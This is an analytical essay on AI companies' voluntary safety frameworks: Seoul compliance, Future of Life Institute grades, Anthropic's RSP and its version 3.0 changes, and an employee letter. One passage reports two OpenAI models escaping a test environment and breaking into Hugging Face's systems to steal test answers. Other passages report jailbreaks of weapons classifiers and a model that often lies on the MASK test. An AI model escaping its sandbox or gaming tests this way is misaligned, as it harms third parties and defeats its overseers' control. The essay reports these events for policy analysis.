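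ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cites the tracker's count of six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that fell short. The last two groups add up to ten, which is consistent with the ten failures that The Midas Project announced. But "full compliance" is generous, since The Midas Project also criticized the risk thresholds of all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete in the same announcement. A company could produce every element the Seoul text asked for and still leave outsiders unsure when it would stop developing or deploying a model.

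Some companies that lacked a safety policy later published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with a published policy, including Naver, G42 and Cohere. METR later removed Nvidia from its list of signatories without a framework, which left 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, the cut-off for evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and almost 16 months after the deadline.

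xAI is the best-documented case of a company publishing its safety framework late. Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August. The company evidently cared enough about the deadline to publish something, even though it was not ready.

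The August version set an unusually clear threshold. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to think false. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Because the threshold was a number, only the question of which models it covered was open to dispute. Gallagher responds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. The next model she mentions, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The threshold may have influenced how xAI built that model, or the score may have been luck.

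### Grading what the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework on time is only weak evidence that it is good. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, tries to judge quality as well. In its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert graded the areas closest to their own field, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

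Safety frameworks are one of the six areas. The institute took its four indicators for this area from SaferAI, a non-profit that also publishes its own ratings of frameworks, but the institute's panel decided the grades. The indicators cover how a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds for them, reduces them, and decides who is responsible.

| Company | Signed the Seoul text | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall score |
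|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

The panel found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, risk tiers and a named officer in charge, although one reviewer said the company's retreat from its pause commitment had weakened frameworks across the industry. The main complaints applied to nearly every company. Few thresholds are quantitative, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards, and it is often unclear who can stop a launch. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and reviewers could not identify a body at Google DeepMind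 that could halt deployment independently of its executives. They found no defined decision-maker at xAI, which in their view made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The grades for frameworks reflect more than the documents themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, yet they finished only one step below xAI, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. The grades are also weak evidence of whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic told the institute that most of the measures in its framework were fully in operation. The index reports the same for Meta and describes implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' reports and has to assume they are true.

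Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The index reflects some of that outlook. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models like its own, because the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

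### When a company and its critics disagree

Individual disputes show what the two sides are arguing about, which is lost when a company's conduct is reduced to a score. Anthropic promised in its first policy, in September 2023, to define AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards. The newsletter Obsolete reported that the policy then in force did not publicly define Level 4.

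An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for Level 4. Obsolete included this reply but pointed out that the original promise had been more specific. The promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which Anthropic was to define before training Level 3 models, but the new policy did not include them. The main page listing policy changes did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, though a marked-up PDF linked from that page did. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, pointing out that changes required board approval.

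Anthropic complied with the policy in force in May 2025, having changed its 2023 promise about seven months before it fell due. But anyone who had relied on the 2023 text did not get what Anthropic had promised. Because people could reasonably disagree about whether there had been a breach, the old promise was of little use as a signal for joint action.

Disputes over Google's commitments have mostly been about missing documents. Obsolete reports that in spring 2025 Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, and that the first version had few details. A similar argument followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. Under its framework, Google promises evaluations whenever an update materially increases performance. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared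 with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. The timing makes that plausible, but Google has not confirmed it in any reply she quotes. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, but outsiders could not check.

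### Proposals for outside reviews

In each of these cases, the company judged its own compliance. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle a dispute over compliance before a model is released. The simplest remedy is an outside review of whether the company did what its framework says. A reviewer with confidential access could establish whether Google ran its tests. The reviewer could also inspect a company's defences against the theft of model weights without making the details public, which would resolve many of the ambiguous zeros in the White House scores.

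Few independent reviews examine whether companies follow their own safety procedures. The Future of Life Institute's panel credited Anthropic with committing to such reviews, but one reviewer found no independent audit of its safety evaluations. The panel found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and recommended that Meta establish one. Outside testers examine some models before release, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them, which limits their independence. OpenAI also said it completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use.

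Gallagher supports independent audits and mentions a new institute, AVERI, that is starting to build the means to carry them out. But she warns that a company with a vague framework would pass easily, and that companies might respond to audits by making their frameworks vaguer. She therefore wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. In American accounting, a non-profit board writes the rules that companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

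As a cheaper option, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it has done about each promise. They also want companies to report what they changed because of each promise, which a compliance audit would not reveal.

### Who chose to sign

Two patterns in the White House scores look like evidence that commitments work. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

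These are largely the same pattern, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum. The one that does not, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early without being a member did not go with a high score.

Forum membership might itself help companies keep their commitments. The forum has published technical reports on how to put frameworks into practice, and Wang and colleagues say these were partly meant to make voluntary commitments easier to keep. Its members also agreed to share information about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute reports that in February 2026 the forum said they had done so, without saying which companies had shared what. Amazon and Meta, which joined only in May 2024, scored lowest of the six members, as one would expect if membership improved conduct over time.

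Other explanations fit the four founding members' scores just as well. These companies may have cared more about safety from the start, or had more staff to test models and write reports. The scoring method also accounts for about three of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Companies could earn one of the 30 points by belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of those that earned it did so through the Frontier Model Forum.

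Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If companies sign promises that they find easy to keep, this selection effect will make signatories score well even if signing changes nothing. The White House approached companies that were prominent in AI, and each could refuse, so the signatories were not a random sample.

In the 2026 index, the seven Seoul signatories in the table have an average overall score of 1.45, against 0.67 for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not sign. The whole difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The other three signatories, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral, average 0.62, slightly less than the two non-signatories. This suggests that signing alone is a weak guide to conduct. The comparison is rough, however, and cannot show whether signing helps, because it includes only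 two non-signatories, both Chinese and both working under different regulations.

A better test would be to score the same companies on the same indicators in June 2023, the month before the first White House signing, and measure how much each had changed by the end of 2024. This could produce quite a different ranking. A company that rose from 10% to 40% after signing would have changed more than one that stayed at 80% throughout, though its published score would be half as high. Even then, companies might have changed for reasons other than the commitments, such as their models becoming more dangerous or customers wanting reassurance.

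## How a published framework coordinates a company's own staff

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct before and after it signs a commitment, but they cannot see how the commitment affected its staff. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023, could observe this from inside Anthropic, which he joined full-time in January 2025 to work on its RSP. He led the rewrite that became version 3.0. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), posted on the day of the rewrite, explains how he thinks the old policy changed his colleagues' behaviour.

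He had hoped frameworks would act as forcing functions. If a company has said it is unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, it will try hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. The promise does not have to be ironclad for this to work. He doubts that Anthropic's staff ever put the policy's safety goals ahead of everything else, and thinks most of its force came from common knowledge. Everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it, by acting or failing to act, could expect colleagues to object and perhaps go to someone more senior.

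### Many teams with one goal

Karnofsky's best example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering questions it should refuse. He says researchers prioritized Anthropic's weapons classifiers largely because the RSP pressured them to meet the ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic had to invent the classifiers, and its engineers had to build them into the systems that serve Claude to customers, keep them reliable and cheap to run, and adapt those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. The company also had to make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. The people involved had different managers, priorities and ideas about what was dangerous.

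The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, took part in decisions across the company that might weaken the safeguards and met regularly with people from many departments. Karnofsky reported to this officer and advised teams on what they had to do to meet the standard.

The teams faced a coordination problem like the one between the two developers, but with more participants. One team's work is largely wasted if another team leaves a gap that attackers can use. In a hypothetical example, six teams must each do their part, and each decides independently. If one team thinks each of the other five has an 80% chance of doing its part, it should expect only a 33% chance that all five will. If a publicly backed goal raises each chance to 95%, the combined chance rises to 77%. Slightly more confidence in each colleague can therefore persuade a busy team that the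 effort is worthwhile. Without the policy, Karnofsky would have expected some people to prioritise the work and others not to, which would have left the models easy to jailbreak.

Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved the effort it received, and other people dispute how much Anthropic achieved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented under his post that people could still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort, and that this was a small obstacle for anyone serious about building a biological weapon. Another commenter pointed out that Habryka's evidence concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's safeguards did not cover at the time. One of the researchers behind that evidence agreed, but added that the team had later got past the biological safeguards too, after about 40 hours of work, and had reported the jailbreak, which no longer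 works.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. To write it, Karnofsky and his colleagues had to collect information from across the company, which showed them where the safeguards were weakest. Since then, when staff have considered granting an exemption or changing the classifiers, someone has often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. Such changes aren't forbidden, but everyone knows they will have to be explained publicly, so a proposal that would be hard to defend meets resistance early.

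### A target that staff interpreted differently

The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky credits the RSP with a concerted effort to reach the ASL-3 standard. Much of that effort went into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave a company's systems, so that stealing a model's very large weight files would take a long time. He welcomes the extra security capacity Anthropic built but is less sure that so much of it should have gone to protecting weights. He worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

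Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders, in which case, he says, Anthropic would probably have met it without the bandwidth controls. Anthropic did not settle on the weaker interpretation until version 2.2, in the month it activated the safeguards.

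If a framework's wording is vague, a security engineer who objects to a shortcut based on a strict interpretation cannot count on support from a colleague who interprets it more loosely. Investors and customers face the same problem, but employees work together and can ask each other how they interpret the wording.

### When a threshold is costly to admit

Karnofsky says people generally understood the next safety levels to require protection against state-backed attackers. He also says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to build that protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar.

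The urgency that had surrounded ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to a five-kilometre race, in which he would run faster trying to beat his personal record than trying to beat the world record.

The distant goals also put pressure on the people assessing risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thinks this would have been extremely damaging to the company and done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He later clarified that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable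 judgements.

Any company that judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold will face this temptation. A promise to pause impresses rivals more because keeping it would hurt the company, but that also gives the company's own assessors a reason to find that the threshold has not been crossed. A commenter called aysja argued that the pressure Karnofsky described casts doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. Version 3.0 relieves the pressure by dropping the commitment to pause, but in aysja's view this leaves the company free to release very unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that people often feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, and that this is not a failure of governance.

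He also warns that staff who consider a safeguard unreasonable may follow the letter of the policy and ignore its purpose. The extra work often falls on the employees who care most about safety, leaving them less time for work they think matters more. He describes these as general risks of demanding policies and gives no example of Anthropic staff evading a rule.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky expects that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will still give staff a strong incentive to meet these goals, although he calls this an open question. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more sceptical. He argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that public anger at broken commitments enforced the old policy, and that a company that misses an aspiration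 will not look bad enough for the threat of anger to have the same effect.

### How much the account can prove

Karnofsky is an insider describing a single company, and he has no control group. He also helped invent RSPs and then led the effort to replace this one, so he has reasons both to credit the old policy and to criticize it. A commenter added that he stands to gain financially from Anthropic through his marriage.

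Judging by Karnofsky's account, staff effort at Anthropic seems to have depended on what the policy required and whether they could achieve it, and not only on how worried they were. The company worked urgently towards ASL-3 but not towards the next level, which dealt with greater dangers. In security, the measures that helped meet the written standard got more attention than others that he thinks may have mattered as much. These differences are hard to explain just by saying that Anthropic attracts people who worry about dangerous models and would have built safeguards anyway. However, this inference relies on his description, and staff may have done less about the next level simply because nobody knew how to reach it.

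People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about how much of its safety work depended on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Habryka wrote that most of the safety work in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around the RSP. Karnofsky replied that the policy had provided an organising framework for a lot of the work, which is different from being the reason for it. Habryka then lowered his estimate to roughly 15–20%. Both gave impressions rather than counts of projects or staff hours.

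Evidence from other companies is thinner. Habryka believes developing frameworks was the main focus of the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at least in 2024, but he works at neither company, and a safety team can spend a year on a framework that product teams ignore. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that substantive uptake elsewhere was "somewhat limited". Karnofsky expects little from a framework that a company adopted to look good, because frameworks have most of their impact through employees who take them seriously. An employee who notices a breach also needs someone to report it to. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI, so Karnofsky's mechanism would probably work poorly there.

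OpenAI had an opportunity to use its framework in July 2026, after two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policies, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote on 29 July, but it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. In the statement Nolan quotes, the company gives the incident as its reason and does not mention a threshold. A company without a framework might have done the same, and the only people known to have invoked the threshold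 were outsiders.

### Staff who relied on the policy

A framework might also help staff hold their leaders to account. Employees can turn down a job, quit or object in public, but like the investor and customer in the earlier example, each has a reason to wait unless the others seem likely to join in.

In the discussion of version 3.0, aysja wrote that many people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, including when making career decisions. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans as a result. He could not recall encountering such a case himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

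Thomas told a critic that the RSP "definitely played some role" in recruiting people concerned about safety, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He added that he and other Anthropic employees had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. When he questioned them about an earlier promise that he thought Anthropic had broken, they said he should hold the company to the RSP instead.

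Habryka also links to a public example, in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, answered that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing" were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only been explaining what the policy's conditions were, and had not claimed that they would never change. Thomas agrees that the quotation is a bad example, although he expects that others did use the RSP to dismiss critics.

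These exchanges are good evidence that employees used the policy to defend their company. They are weaker evidence that it affected where people worked, because they contain no example of a person who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Thomas also says the RSP was a significantly smaller factor in recruitment than the idea that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. People seem to have picked up that idea mostly in conversation, which suggests that a shared impression can attract staff without a published text.

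The RSP's text became more useful once Anthropic changed course, because critics could quote it and what employees had publicly said about it. By contrast, Habryka concedes that the evidence for the frontier promise is largely private, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether Anthropic broke it. The RSP's text also helped Anthropic, because it had always allowed the board to amend the policy. People who believed the company had bound itself to pause were relying partly on the document and partly on employees who described it as stronger than it was.

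Habryka thinks the reliance extended well beyond Anthropic. He estimates that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety went into plans built on if-then commitments, either at AI companies or at organisations such as METR that test models for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky disagrees. He points out that interest in such tests predated if-then commitments and that the tests have other uses. He also doubts that most people in the field worked on either the tests or the commitments.

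### Leaving, staying and objecting

Employees who think their leaders have broken a promise can leave for a rival. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, listed 21 people at Anthropic who she believed had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though she expected to be wrong about one or two. These moves make a threat to leave credible. But they do not show that people leave because a company has broken its framework, since shared concerns or a better opportunity can be reason enough. Two of the people on her list, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, co-founded Anthropic before any company had published a safety framework.

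Anthropic's staff had time to compare views on version 3.0 and could have objected to it together. Thomas says that discussions of something like it were widely accessible to employees as early as January 2025, and that even more employees could see drafts similar to the final text for at least three months before its release. Yet the employees Mowshowitz quotes mostly defended the change. Sam Bowman wrote that Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still had some weight. Thomas considered the new policy a substantial improvement, although reading the drafts made him feel something like grief for the spirit of the original. Bowman and Hubinger were still at Anthropic five months later.

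Staff may have been able to restrain their leaders but chosen not to. An employee who thinks that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful company has no reason to punish anyone for dropping the promise. Habryka's less flattering explanation is that the senior employees who had defended the RSP helped to draft it, probably took part in the decision to change it, and have become very rich from the company's success. On either explanation, the text made the change easy to recognise, but the people best placed to object did not want to.

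### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The letter had 1,224 signatories by the time Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026).

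The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They say every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

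The letter does not mention any company's framework. Mowshowitz reprints explanations from eight signatories at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none appeals to a capability threshold. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI comes closest, citing his employer's stated position that humans should remain in control of AI development and that democratic processes should decide its pace. Anthropic cited its own research on self-improving AI systems when it endorsed the letter. The Hugging Face breach had also alarmed people across the industry shortly before. Shared concern probably did much more than the frameworks to bring the signatories together.

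The frameworks may still have contributed by disappointing people. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause alone five months earlier, and the signatories now wanted governments to help create an option that no company could create by itself. The order of events fits this explanation, but the connection doesn't appear in any of the eight statements.

The letter is an example of how a public text can coordinate people. Before the letter, an OpenAI researcher who wanted the option to slow down might not have known how many people at Google or Anthropic felt the same way. The public list let everyone see this at once. Mowshowitz took it as evidence that support was stronger than he and others had thought. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, largely because of the letter.

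Support varied between companies. Using employee numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask calculated on launch day that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the signatories include Google employees outside DeepMind. The three companies rank in the same order in the Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks. A good framework might make staff more willing to speak up, or people who already worry about AI may prefer to work at Anthropic. Three companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

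The letter is weak evidence that staff can restrain their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so most signatories did not have to oppose their employers. But 267 of the launch-day signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have expected to suffer for signing, and more people would presumably have been afraid to sign a letter that criticised a particular company for breaking its framework.

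Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thinks the signatories were too timid. He complains that readers will take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests, while many signatories have human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz believes the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it because it let people who disagree about the danger all sign. But the signatories did not name a capability or an event that should trigger a slowdown. An employee who later decides it is time to slow down will not be able to show colleagues that they had already agreed to do so at that point.

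## How developers copy, match and withdraw commitments

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" learned from a public list how many people at other companies shared their worries. Companies have been able to read each other's promises since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Other developers have since copied much of its structure. Anthropic has also made some of its promises depend on what rivals do, and in February 2026 it gave up its promise to pause.

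### Twelve frameworks with similar parts

In December 2025, METR compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. It looked for nine elements and found all nine in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Companies whose frameworks lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous uses of a model | 12 | None |
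| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| A schedule for tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

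Every company promises some oversight and some limits on dangerous uses, but a third of them set no conditions for halting development, the step that would probably cost them most.

Some of the frameworks are also close in wording. Anthropic's weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical training, and G42's threshold concerns a person with only introductory experience of biology. Microsoft's "high" risk level covers help for someone with a STEM education, and OpenAI's covers help for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta each add a higher level for experts or well-funded groups that want to make something new.

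The companies' thresholds still use different baselines. Anthropic compared a model's help with the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. A model that adds a lot to the tools of 2021 but little to those of 2023 would cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) finds similar "bones" in the three companies' policies, but the terms also differ. Anthropic writes of capability thresholds, Google DeepMind of critical capability levels, and OpenAI of high and critical capabilities in tracked categories. An official who wants to argue that a model has crossed a threshold must therefore first specify which company's threshold they mean.

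### Why the frameworks look alike

Rivals may have copied Anthropic, but they may also have been answering the same governments or listening to the same advisers.

The Seoul deadline does not easily explain the earliest frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before they signed the Seoul text, as METR noted in its first comparison in August 2024. A company that knew the summit was coming might still have hurried. Anthropic counts the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies among the successes of its RSP.

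The deadline better explains why the other nine companies published frameworks later. METR counts 20 signatories of the Seoul text, including four that joined after the original 16. Its index names six signatories without a framework and lists IBM and Samsung separately. Those eight and the 12 companies with frameworks add up to 20, so apparently every company with a framework has also signed the Seoul text. If Anthropic's example had been enough by itself, some company outside the Seoul group would probably have published a framework too.

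The Seoul text also gave companies an outline, so a similar structure is weak evidence that the later companies copied Anthropic. Details outside that outline, such as the science student who wants to build a weapon, are stronger evidence. Even these could have come from a common adviser, because METR and Karnofsky developed the idea of RSPs in 2023 and pitched it to companies. From August 2024, a company could also borrow wording from METR's comparison, which included extracts from the first three policies.

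Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis of version 3.0, believe that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably published theirs mainly because of Anthropic's example, and the other companies mainly because of the Seoul deadline. If so, the frameworks may be less durable than their number suggests, because a company that published one to meet a deadline has less reason to keep its demanding parts once the deadline has passed.

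In China, voluntary commitments have spread further than frameworks. METR's index points to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how China's AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul text. None of the Chinese companies listed by METR and the Future of Life Institute has published a framework, so American developers have no published threshold to tell them when one of these rivals would stop.

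### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that fears being the only careful one can include an exception in its framework for when rivals are less careful. METR recommended this from the start. In 2023 it advised that a developer might keep building stronger models if its rivals posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

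Anthropic's first policy contained only a narrow version of this escape clause. As GovAI recounts, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was heading for an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version broadened the clause so that an ordinary careless competitor, not just a reckless one, could trigger it.

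Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals were careless. Version 3.0 starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Under both designs, Anthropic is careful when its rivals are, but the outcomes differ if two developers adopt the same policy. Under the old design, both start with strong safeguards, and neither has grounds to use its escape clause. Under the new one, both start with weaker safeguards and wait for evidence that the other has done more. Neither has a reason to move first in either case, so whether they end up careful depends on the safeguards they start with.

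An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out three promises of this kind:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it does.
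- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first two promises apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has promised least for the most competitive situation, because neither promise requires a delay if it is level with its rivals, or slightly ahead, and one of them is careless or secretive.

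The third promise applies more often. It depends on what the competitor spent, so even an expensive safeguard can qualify. This could help a good invention spread, for example if one company works out how to block dangerous questions without annoying its customers. The promise is less useful for safeguards that work only if a company holds back its model until they are ready. Williams and Freund think the promise supports a race to the top, and they encourage other companies to copy it.

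Karnofsky expects this appendix to have little effect, good or bad. He says it signals intentions but does not solve a coordination problem, because Anthropic can rarely know how well rivals protect their models or how capable their unreleased models are. He fears that if Anthropic promised to pause unless it had proof of rivals' good conduct, it could be forced into a costly pause that nobody thinks wise. But he thinks such promises could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom if all the leading companies were as open as Anthropic intends to be.

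### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic used to present its RSP as a public promise not to build or release a model that could do catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 drops this language and the promise to pause that it implied. Anthropic also moved its most demanding security goal, protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it will make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new list of risks omits radiological and nuclear weapons, and GovAI found no explanation for this in the policy.

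Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. Its policy still provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for anonymous complaints and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures.

Anthropic also took on a new duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and any unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must assess the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments.

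Part of the old escape clause survives in the Risk Reports. Anthropic may still argue that its models add little to a danger that rivals would create anyway. If the danger across the industry is high and this argument helps to justify going ahead, the report must compare the company's models and safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The old policy attached similar duties to any use of the escape clause, but the promise that the clause allowed Anthropic to set aside is no longer in the policy.

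Later versions restored a little of what Anthropic had removed. Since April, Anthropic has stated in the appendix that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations that the three promises do not cover (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). It describes this change as mostly a clarification. Another amendment that month let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers.

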